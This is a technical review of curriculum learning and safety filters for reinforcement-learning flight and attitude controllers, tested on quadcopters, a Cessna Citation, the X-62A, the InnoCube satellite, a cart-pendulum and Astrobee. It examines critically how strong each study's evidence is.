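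Without wind, the machine rests at zero, where the controller's slope is 2. An integrator always lags by 90 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 90 degrees, or π/2 radians. The crossover frequency equals the slope, so the delay margin is π/2 divided by 2, or 0.785 seconds.

If a steady wind pushes with a strength of 4, the machine comes to rest at *x* = 1, where the control action cancels the wind and the slope is 6. The delay margin falls to π/2 divided by 6, or 0.262 seconds, although neither the network nor the machine has changed.

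With an actual delay of 0.2 seconds in the loop, the remaining margins are as follows.

| | No wind, slope 2 | Steady wind, slope 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | 11.9 decibels | 2.3 decibels |
| Phase margin | 67 degrees | 21 degrees |

The controller meets the usual requirement comfortably in still air but fails both parts of it in the wind. With a 0.4-second delay, it would still settle at zero in still air, but in the wind its oscillations around the new resting point would grow. Tests from a thousand starting positions in still air might all succeed without revealing this.

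These margins also apply only to small deviations. Even if the air was still at first, a gust that moved the machine to 0.8 would take it into the steeper part of the network. Disturbance margins proved over a whole region cover such larger pushes, but the proofs described earlier account for little or no delay.

### Learning one axis at a time

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to make the learning itself safe, so that a controller could train on a real aircraft. Pollack (2019), in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control*, combined a curriculum with a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the machine carries it out. Pollack and van Kampen (2020) published the method as a conference paper, *Safe Curriculum Learning for Optimal Flight Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, and all the experiments were simulations.

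The filter is called SHERPA. It needs a rough model of the machine and a sensor that detects when a dangerous state is near.

1. The controller proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the result with several versions of the model, whose parameters differ within a stated range of error.
3. It searches for a backup, a short sequence of further actions that keeps every version within states already known to be safe and ends close to a state that the machine has visited before.
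4. If the filter finds a backup, it lets the action through. Otherwise it tries a different action or follows a backup it found earlier.

Step 3 guards against states that are within the limits but make failure unavoidable, such as a quadcopter rolling outwards too fast to stop. No backup can recover from these states, so the filter should reject any action that leads to one.

Pollack first tested the combination on a row of three masses joined by springs and dampers. One spring had negative stiffness, which made the system unstable. The outermost mass had to stay within a fixed distance of its resting position. The curriculum began with one mass and added the others one by one, copying the network's parameters to the new connections each time. The filter's model allowed the spring and damper values to be off by up to 25 per cent in either direction.

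He ran 25 trials of each of three methods. Without a curriculum or filter, the controller broke the limit many times before it learned to stabilise the masses. With the filter alone, it broke the limit less often but learned more slowly, and the filter often failed to find a backup within its allowed number of attempts. Adding the curriculum reduced violations considerably further, and the controller became roughly as accurate as the one trained without a curriculum or filter.

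The curriculum helped the filter because the filter predicts how the machine would move under the current controller. If that controller is poor, small differences between versions of the model quickly produce widely different predictions, and few backups work for every version. A controller from the previous stage that already stabilises most of the system keeps the predictions close.

The second experiment used a nonlinear model of a small commercial quadcopter, the Parrot AR 2.0. In the first stage, the network controlled only pitch, while a simple conventional controller handled roll and yaw. In the second stage, the network also took over roll. Tilt had to stay within 30 degrees and speed within 3 metres per second. The final controller was more accurate than one trained on both axes from the beginning, and it broke the limits less often. However, the comparison used single runs, with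 perfect sensors, motors that responded instantly and no wind.

The filter's protection was also weaker than the description suggests. The original version calculated bounds on every possible outcome, but the bounds grew so fast that the filter rejected too much. Pollack replaced them with a sample of models, ten for the masses and two for the quadcopter. Predictions from this sample can miss a possible outcome, so the protection holds only with some probability.

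Pollack fixed the stages in advance, with no test for advancing, and recommended that later work use the learner's progress to decide when to move on. He did say that moving on is safe only if the old controller already keeps the new, larger system stable. He also pointed out that every limit has to be known from the first stage, because an early controller can't avoid a danger that the filter doesn't include.

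### Measuring the aircraft while learning to fly it

Pollack's filter needed a model before training began. In *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns* (2022), De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen had the program estimate one during training. It records each state, the action taken and the next state, then fits a linear model to these records. The remaining errors give a range of uncertainty for each parameter, which the filter uses in its predictions.

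However, the filter cannot protect the system until it has a model. In the test with three masses, the first model was ready after 5.8 seconds, and until then nothing prevented the system from entering a dangerous state. On a real aircraft, these unprotected seconds would come when the controller was least experienced.

That test also gives limited evidence for the filter, because the curriculum alone kept the masses within their limits until the researchers added measurement noise. They added it partly to make the filter's benefit visible.

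For the quadcopter, the curriculum had five steps. The network first learned to follow yaw commands, then took over roll, pitch and altitude, one per step, while a conventional controller handled the rest. When the network had to learn everything at once, it found no stable controller in 170 seconds, and the roll and pitch angles constantly exceeded their 30-degree limits. With the curriculum alone, it learned all four but still exceeded the limits while learning roll and again while learning pitch. Adding the filter prevented both violations.

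In the fifth step, the researchers stopped the training, converted the controller's commands into rotor speeds and checked that its error stayed below 0.05. This resembles an advancement test because it measures a frozen controller against a stated number. To check for overfitting, they used test commands that differed from the training commands. For example, the altitude command was twice as large but half as fast, so the highest commanded vertical speed stayed at 1.26 metres per second. The simulation and the controller are linear, so a larger command only scales up the response unless the rotors reach their limits. The check therefore provides little evidence about large motions of a real quadcopter.

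The simulation leaves out effects that matter near its safety limit. In the linear model, tilt doesn't affect height, but a real quadcopter tilted by 30 degrees loses 13 per cent of its upward thrust and, unless the controller compensates, accelerates downwards at about 1.3 metres per second squared.

De Buysscher and colleagues also found that the filter's interventions could lead to more interventions. The program adds small random movements to the controls because it can't estimate a model from an aircraft that hardly moves. When the filter replaces an action, these movements disappear. The model then becomes less certain, which makes backups harder to find, so the filter intervenes more often and removes still more of the movements. The filter also ran at least 270 times too slowly for flight, taking over three hours on a laptop from 2013 to process 40 simulated seconds on two axes.

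The Delft curricula widen the set of axes that the network controls, whereas many others widen the task or the starting conditions. *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) describes a three-stage curriculum for stabilising a quadcopter. The resulting controller outperformed one trained in a single stage with the same reward, and needed less computation. The researchers tested it from random initial conditions and with disturbances.

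### A teacher that chooses the resets

Another way to protect a learner is to move it to a safe state whenever it gets into trouble. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020), a second program, called the teacher, does this. The teacher has a fixed list of interventions, each with a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner when it enters one. The teacher uses one intervention at a time and decides when to switch to the next.

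Training is safe if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single action can take the learner from outside the trigger states directly into an unsafe one. For an aeroplane, the triggers would have to lie well before the danger, because recovery takes time. An aeroplane descending at 50 metres per second loses 100 metres if it levels out at a steady rate over 4 seconds, so at that speed of descent the trigger must lie more than 100 metres above the ground.

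A separate condition covers what happens once the teacher is gone. Let *κ* be the average number of failures per episode permitted in service. During training, the learner may fail at most *κᵢ* times per episode and need rescuing at most *τᵢ* times. It will then meet the service limit if

$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

The formula treats each rescue as a possible failure. One intervention in the experiments tolerated 0.1 rescues per episode, so by itself it could guarantee nothing better than one failure in ten episodes.

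The teacher switches to the next intervention when the learner's average reward is above one threshold and its rate of violations is below another. It trains a series of learners, adjusting these thresholds and the order of the interventions after each one based on that learner's final performance.

Turchetta's team tested this in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a flat pad amid rough ground that it can't sense. One intervention kept the craft in a narrow funnel above the pad, and the other kept it in a wider one. The teacher learned to start with the narrow funnel and then switch to the wide one. The table gives averages over ten learners for each method.

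| Training method | Failures during training | Failure rate afterwards, without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |

The teacher's curriculum prevented nearly all of the crashes during training, but the finished controller crashed slightly more often than one trained without protection. With noisy sensors it crashed less often, at 10.5 per cent against 11.8 per cent, so the curriculum doesn't seem to consistently increase crashes after training. The narrow funnel had the fewest failures in training and by far the most afterwards, so a safe training record is poor evidence that the finished controller is safe.

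The thresholds test the learner before it advances, unlike the timetables used at Delft, but the current intervention stays in place during the test. In another task, crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the gentlest resets put the learner back only one step. Learners trained only with these resets stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would have been final in deployment. The best curriculum switched from these resets to one that sent the learner back to the start.

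Resets like those in Lunar Lander, which set the craft's velocity to zero, are possible only in simulation. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so a teacher for a real one would need a recovery controller that works from every trigger state. SHERPA needs a model to search for such a recovery as it runs. Turchetta's teacher needs no model, but the engineer who designs the triggers and recoveries still has to know roughly how the aircraft behaves near them.

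### Learning on board a Cessna Citation

Delft's research aircraft is a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engined business jet. *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft* describes an early learning controller for this aircraft, which flew only in a detailed simulation. The controller learned a nearly optimal way of flying during the simulated flight, without previous training or a model of the aircraft.

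*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports flight tests of a learning controller on a Citation II. The controller repeatedly fits a simple linear model to recent flight data and uses it to improve its own gains. It is meant to keep the aircraft under control after a failure that no designer foresaw. The paper describes the tests as the world's first demonstration of such a system on an aircraft in the CS-25 class, the European certification category for large aeroplanes. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) also present flight-test work on these controllers in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, which appeared in a journal.

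Build-up is harder for a controller that learns in flight. Margins calculated before take-off apply to the gains the controller had then, and ten minutes of learning may change those gains. The engineers would have to recalculate the margins during the flight, limit how far the gains can move, or show that the learning rule keeps them within safe bounds. A successful flight is also weaker evidence about the next one, because the controller may learn something different in different weather.

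### Learned agents in a fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022 under the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, said that the pilots had tested the software from varying starting conditions and against simulated opponents. They had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations.

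DARPA announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had flown against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The team built up to this in stages, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots were on board throughout and could switch the software off, but according to DARPA they didn't need to during the dogfights.

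This is the order of the flight tests. The controllers learned the manoeuvres in simulation, possibly in a different order.

The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. That is fast for military aviation, but it limits how far the results can be combined, because the later flights tested different software from the earlier ones. Even if a single unchanged controller had flown all 21 from randomly drawn starts without a pilot needing to take over, pilots might still need to take over on as many as 13 per cent of flights, at 95 per cent confidence. The flights are better evidence that the simulations were accurate enough for testing to continue, which is the usual purpose of build-up.

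In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during a test of the software. DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, extends the work to several aircraft fighting beyond visual range.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Civil certification starts from a written description of the conditions in which a function is meant to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this the operational design domain in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The developer has to state the range of each condition, show that the training and test data are complete and representative for that domain, and give evidence that the function will perform on data it hasn't seen. The system also has to detect when it leaves the domain in operation.

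Complete coverage has to include combinations of conditions. Suppose a controller trains at 75 metres per second near sea level and at 150 metres per second at an altitude of 10 kilometres, so the data include the lowest and highest values of both speed and altitude. At 150 metres per second near sea level, the air pushes on the control surfaces four times as hard as in the first training condition and about three times as hard as in the second, so the loop gain could be about three times as high as any in training. Separate lists of the speeds and altitudes covered would not show this gap.

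EASA's 2024 guidance doesn't yet cover controllers like the ones in this section. It deals with functions that learn from fixed data sets and stay unchanged in service, so it excludes learning during operation, as on the Citation. It leaves reinforcement learning for a later edition.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for the safety of artificial intelligence similarly separates learned systems, which are frozen before they enter service, from learning systems, which continue to change. Developers can test a learned system before approval much as they test other software, but a learning system needs some form of assurance that continues during operation. The roadmap proposes starting with applications where a failure would do little harm and moving to more critical ones as experience grows.

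## A satellite controller trained in simulation and tested in orbit

InnoCube is a 34-centimetre satellite that the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built to try out new technology. It has been orbiting about 520 kilometres up since January 2025. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in simulation to point the satellite, then uploaded the network and tested it in space. The network doesn't learn during flight.

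### Turning a satellite with reaction wheels

InnoCube changes its attitude, the direction it faces, with three reaction wheels. These are small flywheels on electric motors, one for each axis. When a motor spins its wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way, because their total angular momentum stays the same. If the satellite and its wheels both start at rest, then

$$I_{\text{sat}}\,\omega_{\text{sat}} = -I_{\text{wheel}}\,\omega_{\text{wheel}}$$

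where *ω* is the speed of rotation and *I* is the moment of inertia, the resistance to a change in rotation. InnoCube is long and thin. About either of its short axes, its moment of inertia is roughly 750 times that of a wheel, so a wheel turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) rotates it at about 8 degrees per second. About the long axis the ratio is only 173, and the same wheel speed gives 35 degrees per second.

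Reaction wheels can store angular momentum but can't get rid of it. The satellite is a weak magnet, so the Earth's magnetic field keeps twisting it, and the wheels have to spin faster to absorb the added momentum. Magnetorquers, coils that become magnets when current flows through them, can cancel much of the satellite's magnetism.

Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the last command and the current and previous second's attitude error, rotation rates and wheel speeds. It returns a torque for each wheel.

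### The two training stages

In the first stage, the team trained a network it calls the base agent, with one part for the wheels and one for the magnetorquers. The team trained the wheel part first, in episodes of 50 simulated seconds. The satellite always started without rotation and had to turn to a random attitude. The reward was higher when the error was shrinking and the rotation was slow, and it rose sharply within about 1 degree of the target.

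The team also used domain randomisation. Nobody knows a satellite's physical properties exactly, so the simulator draws them at random from a range around the best estimate, with new values for each episode. A network trained this way can't rely on one exact set of values. For InnoCube, the simulated moment of inertia varied by up to 15 per cent either side of the estimate on each axis. The simulated sensor noise was a fifth larger than the noise measured on a duplicate of the satellite in a vacuum chamber.

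In the second stage, the team kept only the wheel part and trained it for another billion time steps, which produced the flight agent.

| Training condition | Base agent | Flight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rotation, each axis | 0 | up to 5 degrees per second either way |
| Starting wheel speed | 500 rpm either way | 0 |
| Error in the magnetic compensation | up to 10% | up to 25% |
| Maximum wheel acceleration | 336 rpm per second | 100 rpm per second |
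| Maximum wheel speed | 16,400 rpm | 1,500 rpm (long axis 700) |

The second stage widened the ranges of starting rotation and compensation error, but also removed starts in which the wheels were already turning and reduced what the wheels could do. Both stages ran for a fixed number of steps, and the paper mentions no success rate that the base agent had to reach before the second stage began.

The 25 per cent was barely wide enough. On one axis InnoCube's own magnetism measured 0.459 ampere square metres, and a single coil can cancel about 0.35, which leaves 24 per cent. The team had planned a second set of coils but dropped them for safety reasons. At 0.31, the lowest coil strength measured in orbit, 32 per cent would remain. The remaining magnetism has little effect in a turn of a minute or two, because the wheels are orders of magnitude stronger than the expected magnetic disturbances.

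### Limits in training and in flight

The flight agent's reward includes a penalty when rotation about any axis exceeds 10 degrees per second. The penalty is five times the square of the excess, so it is 5 at 11 degrees per second and 125 at 15. The satellite's operators recommended the threshold of 10 to leave a margin below the hard limit of 20.

A runtime monitor enforces the hard limit, since faster rotation could strain the flexible antennas and degrade communication. A runtime monitor is separate software that watches a running controller and switches it off or replaces it when a limit is crossed. InnoCube's monitor, the Safety Cage, compares the satellite's measurements with a list of rules. If a rule is broken, it disables the controller, sends no further commands and later turns off the wheels.

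Switching off is a good fallback for InnoCube because its solar panels cover all four long sides and collect enough power even while it tumbles. An aeroplane has no equivalent fallback. Turning off a wheel can still be risky for InnoCube. If the satellite is still and its long-axis wheel is spinning at 700 rpm, stopping the wheel will make the satellite rotate at about 24 degrees per second.

The software also clips the network's commands to keep wheel speed and acceleration within limits. On the first flight, the long-axis wheel was limited to 500 rpm, which can spin a satellite from rest to at most 17 degrees per second. The later limit of 700 rpm allows 24 degrees per second, so the wheel limit alone no longer guarantees that rotation on that axis stays below 20 degrees per second.

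The Safety Cage never intervened during the experiments, so the experiments don't show whether it would act in time. If it checks once a second, like the rest of the attitude software, full torque about the long axis could add 3.5 degrees per second between checks. The cage also doesn't check whether the network was trained for the current situation, so a start at 15 degrees per second, three times the trained maximum, wouldn't break any of its rules.

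A different kind of monitor could cover that gap. In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled the attitude of another small satellite. According to AFRL (2026), the flight also tested a "watchdog" that detects when the network is approaching unverified situations, so that a backup can take over, and "guardrails" that intervene near safety limits. Both ran in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded without letting them control the satellite.

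### From a supervised pass to unattended runs

The first manoeuvre took place on 30 October 2025. At that time the team could run the controller only during passes over a ground station, which last at most about 12 minutes. They used the base agent because they had not yet trained the flight agent. The satellite's wheels could reach 1,000 rpm on the short axes and 500 rpm on the long one, and could accelerate by only 50 rpm per second, about a seventh of the acceleration the agent had trained with.

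InnoCube began about 149 degrees from its target and settled after 114 seconds. It then stayed within 0.7 degrees on every axis for the 276 seconds recorded. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) calls the test a world first for a satellite attitude controller trained by deep reinforcement learning.

Soon afterwards the operators raised the limits to 1,500 and 700 rpm and the acceleration to 100 rpm per second. New software then let the satellite run a list of commands unattended for up to 15 minutes at a time. The flight agent made its reported manoeuvres in December.

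The order of the tests resembles that of an aircraft test programme, starting with small control authority and reducing supervision later. However, Djebko and colleagues give no numerical test that the controller had to pass before it was given more authority or less supervision. The network also changed between the October flight and the December runs.

The 15-minute cap left the base agent's other task, slowing the wheels with the magnetorquers, untested because it takes more than 2,000 seconds (33 minutes). The team named this as its next step. According to *Kleiner Unisatellit seit einem Jahr im Erdorbit* (2026), the satellite's scientific mission was due to end in June 2026, after which a student team would operate it.

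### Results in orbit and in simulation

A manoeuvre counts as settled once the error on all three axes has stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds. On 17 December the flight agent first turned the satellite to its target from whatever attitude it was in, then made the same 120-degree turn six times. The software could relabel the satellite's current attitude as 120 degrees from the target, so the satellite didn't have to return to a starting attitude each time. On 15 December the agent made one opening turn of the same kind and five different large turns. The team then simulated every manoeuvre.

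| | In orbit | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December, first turn | 44 s | 14 s |
| 17 December, six identical turns | 44 to 96 s, average 69 s | 36 to 38 s, average 37 s |
| 17 December, largest error once settled | 0.91 degrees | 0.87 degrees |
| 15 December, first turn | 98 s | 26 s |
| 15 December, five different turns | 52 to 124 s, average 84 s | 38 to 96 s, average 55 s |
| 15 December, largest error once settled | 0.88 degrees | 0.97 degrees |

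(The paper prints 66 seconds for the slowest simulated turn, but its own timestamps give 96.)

The satellite settled as accurately in orbit as in simulation, but usually took much longer. Djebko and colleagues had not modelled several faults in the wheels. After being switched on, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the delay differed between wheels. A wheel near zero speed could also stop responding for several seconds and then jump, which happened twice during a manoeuvre on 8 December that took 132 seconds to settle. On another occasion, one wheel's measured speed jumped by 185 rpm while the satellite's motion showed no change.

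The start-up delay can explain only the slow first turns, because the wheels were already running for the others. The wheels' unresponsiveness near zero speed probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. It may also explain why six turns with the same recorded start took from 44 to 96 seconds, since the condition of the wheels is also part of the starting state. The turns were 120 seconds apart, so the slowest finished with 24 seconds to spare.

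The network had never trained with these delays, but its inputs gave it some information about them. It receives the last command and two successive readings of each wheel's speed, so if a wheel ignores a command, the readings show no change. The team chose not to add the faults to the simulator and retrain the network, because they wanted to test how well it coped without that training.

The errors in the table are also measured against the satellite's own estimate of its attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that determines attitude from the stars, so for these tests the software estimated attitude by adding up the rotation measured by its gyroscopes from an assumed starting attitude. If a gyroscope reads 0.02 degrees per second too high, a typical error for one axis in the team's noise model, the satellite drifts by 2 degrees in 100 seconds while its recorded error stays near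 zero. The results therefore measure how well the network controls the estimated attitude, not how accurately the satellite points at a real target.

### Comparison with the existing controller

InnoCube already had a proportional-derivative controller, which sets the torque from the current error and the rate of rotation. On the same two lists of manoeuvres, it settled within 1 degree in three of seven on the first list and two of six on the second. The team had to relax the limit to 1.8 degrees for the first list and 2 degrees for the second to count all of its manoeuvres as settled.

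This comparison doesn't show that learning produces better controllers. The original mission's strictest accuracy requirement was 17 degrees, so the engineers who tuned the existing controller had not tried to make it precise. The flight agent earned extra reward for errors below 1 degree, the limit used in the comparison. Nobody retuned the older controller for that limit or for the faulty wheels. The older controller also moved the satellite more smoothly, and when it settled on the repeated turn, it took 66 to 74 seconds, about the same as the flight agent's average. Djebko and colleagues present the older controller's results as a reference rather than a direct comparison of the two methods.

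### Two starts outside the trained range

The base agent had trained only from rest. On 30 October it took over a satellite turning at 2.32 degrees per second about one short axis and 1.74 about the long axis. The flight agent had trained from up to 5 degrees per second on each axis, and on 13 December it took over when the satellite was turning at 6.16 degrees per second about the long axis. That manoeuvre settled in 58 seconds, even though the wheels started responding one after another.

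Each of these was a single run. At 95 per cent confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, and only if the start was drawn at random. A nearby start could still fail, as the mirror-image start did for the quadcopter described earlier.

Training may also have included these rotation rates, although no episode began with them. At full training torque, the base agent could increase the rotation rate about a short axis by 2.7 degrees per second in one second. Its wheels began at 500 rpm, and braking one to a standstill turns the satellite at about 4 degrees per second. Its training could therefore have included a turning satellite with a stopped wheel, much like the situation in orbit. The flight agent could go from rest to 6.16 degrees per second about the long axis in under two seconds, and the extra penalty began only at 10 degrees per second.

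The December start was also less demanding than its rotation rate suggests. The satellite turns easily about its long axis, so the wheel could absorb that rotation by spinning at about 180 rpm. Stopping a rotation of 5 degrees per second about a short axis, which the flight agent had practised, takes about 630 rpm.

A harder start, at 12 degrees per second about a short axis, would require the wheel to spin slightly faster than its permitted 1,500 rpm, so no network could stop the rotation with the wheels alone. The runtime monitor wouldn't react until the rotation reached 20 degrees per second. Simulated runs from several thousand starts between 5 and 12 degrees per second would be better evidence about that range than these two flights, as long as the simulator included the wheel faults.

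### A swing-up controller that broke its cart

Transfer from simulation to hardware can also fail immediately. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained one controller to swing up a pendulum on a motorised cart and another to keep it upright. "Zero-shot" means the controllers receive no further training on the real machine.

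The balancing controller worked on the hardware even though it was trained without domain randomisation. Training ended once it could balance the simulated pendulum for 20 seconds in 95 per cent of 5,000 episodes, all of which began within 4.6 degrees of upright. In the laboratory it recovered after the researchers tapped the pendulum as far as 14 degrees.

The first swing-up controller also did well in simulation. On the real cart, it changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped, its plastic wheel broke, and the researchers stopped the experiment after about 2 seconds. When they later added moderate noise to the simulation, they saw the same violent switching, so simulating noise beforehand could have revealed the fault.

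They then put a low-pass filter between the network and the motor. Every 0.01 seconds, the voltage moves a thirtieth of the way towards the network's latest command. If the command flips from −10 to 10 volts, the voltage changes by only 1.3 volts in the first 0.02 seconds. InnoCube's tight torque limits similarly restricted the harm the base agent could do on its first flight.

Xu and Tran next compared several ways of randomising the physical parameters. Their curriculum widened each range steadily from zero over a fixed number of episodes. All the new controllers used the filter. The simulated column gives results out of 100 runs at the highest noise level.

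| Parameters randomised | Final range | Curriculum | Reached upright in simulation | Worked on the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ±10% | 100 episodes | 88 | no |
| All | ±10% | none | unclear | no |
| Three motor parameters | ±5% | 100 episodes | 100 | yes |
| The same three and hinge friction | ±10% | 500 episodes | 88 | no |
| The same three and hinge friction | ±10% | none | 0 | no |
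| None (two controllers) | – | none | 83 and 82 | no |

For the second row, the paper reports that no run reached upright but also gives an average time to reach it, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

The clearest evidence for the curriculum comes from the two controllers with four randomised parameters. Without noise, the one trained with the curriculum reached upright in all 100 runs, while the other never did. The difference between 88 and 82 or 83, however, is small enough to be chance, and each result comes from a single trained network.

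The only controller that worked on the hardware was trained by randomising the three motor parameters. Xu and Tran never trained it without the curriculum, because of how they had written the program, so its success can't show that the curriculum was necessary. Its training also used a narrower range and fewer randomised parameters than the others, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Xu and Tran suggest that the wider ranges may have included unrealistic machines.

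Average reward would have been a misleading test for advancement. The controller that never got the pendulum upright had an average reward of about −915 without noise, better than the −1,329 of its counterpart that always succeeded. Success in simulation was not enough either. Most of these controllers got the pendulum upright in at least 80 per cent of the noisiest simulated runs but failed on the real cart.

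### Testing the edge of a range before widening it

Xu and Tran's ranges widen on a schedule, regardless of how well the controller performs. OpenAI had already introduced automatic domain randomisation in 2019, which makes widening depend on performance, for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Each parameter's range starts as a single value, and the program then tests the edges of the ranges during training.

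1. Set one parameter to an end of its current range and draw the others at random from theirs.
2. Run the controller and record how well it does. Repeat this until there are enough results for that end.
3. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

Suppose a pendulum's mass can currently be between 140 and 160 grams. If the controller does well enough at exactly 160, the program might extend the range to 165. An average over the whole range could hide failures at 160 among many successes at easier masses.

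The test covers one edge at a time, so it rarely includes combinations of extremes. If three other parameters are drawn evenly from their ranges, the chance that all three fall in the hardest tenth is 1 in 1,000.

A later curriculum, for a robot in space, used a simpler test to decide when to raise the difficulty. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres across, that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained a controller for it on 10,000 simulated copies of the robot, with 22 levels of difficulty. At first the goal was always half a metre away and in the same orientation. Later levels varied the goal's position by up to 1.5 metres, its orientation, and the robot's mass by up to 1.5 kilograms. A copy moved up a level when its reward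 had stayed above a threshold for 1,000 time steps, or 16 seconds. Unlike OpenAI's method, this rule doesn't test the edge of the range, so a copy given easy goals might move up too soon.

In simulation, the controller trained with the curriculum reached 92 per cent of its goals, and 89 per cent when the mass ranged from almost nothing to double the normal value. A second controller, trained without the curriculum, reached 10 per cent. According to the paper, the second controller trained only on orientations whose three variable components were positive. If the test also drew negative values, as the curriculum did, about seven in eight test goals were outside that controller's training range. The gap may therefore come partly from the different training ranges rather than the gradual widening.

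Stewart and colleagues then tested the controller in NASA's simulator and on a robot floating on air bearings over a granite table, with and without an arm attached. Under its control, a robot on the space station undocked, rotated, moved to new positions and docked again. It stopped slightly short of the half-metre undocking target, but within the permitted error. The controller trained without the curriculum never ran on a real robot, so the flight doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.
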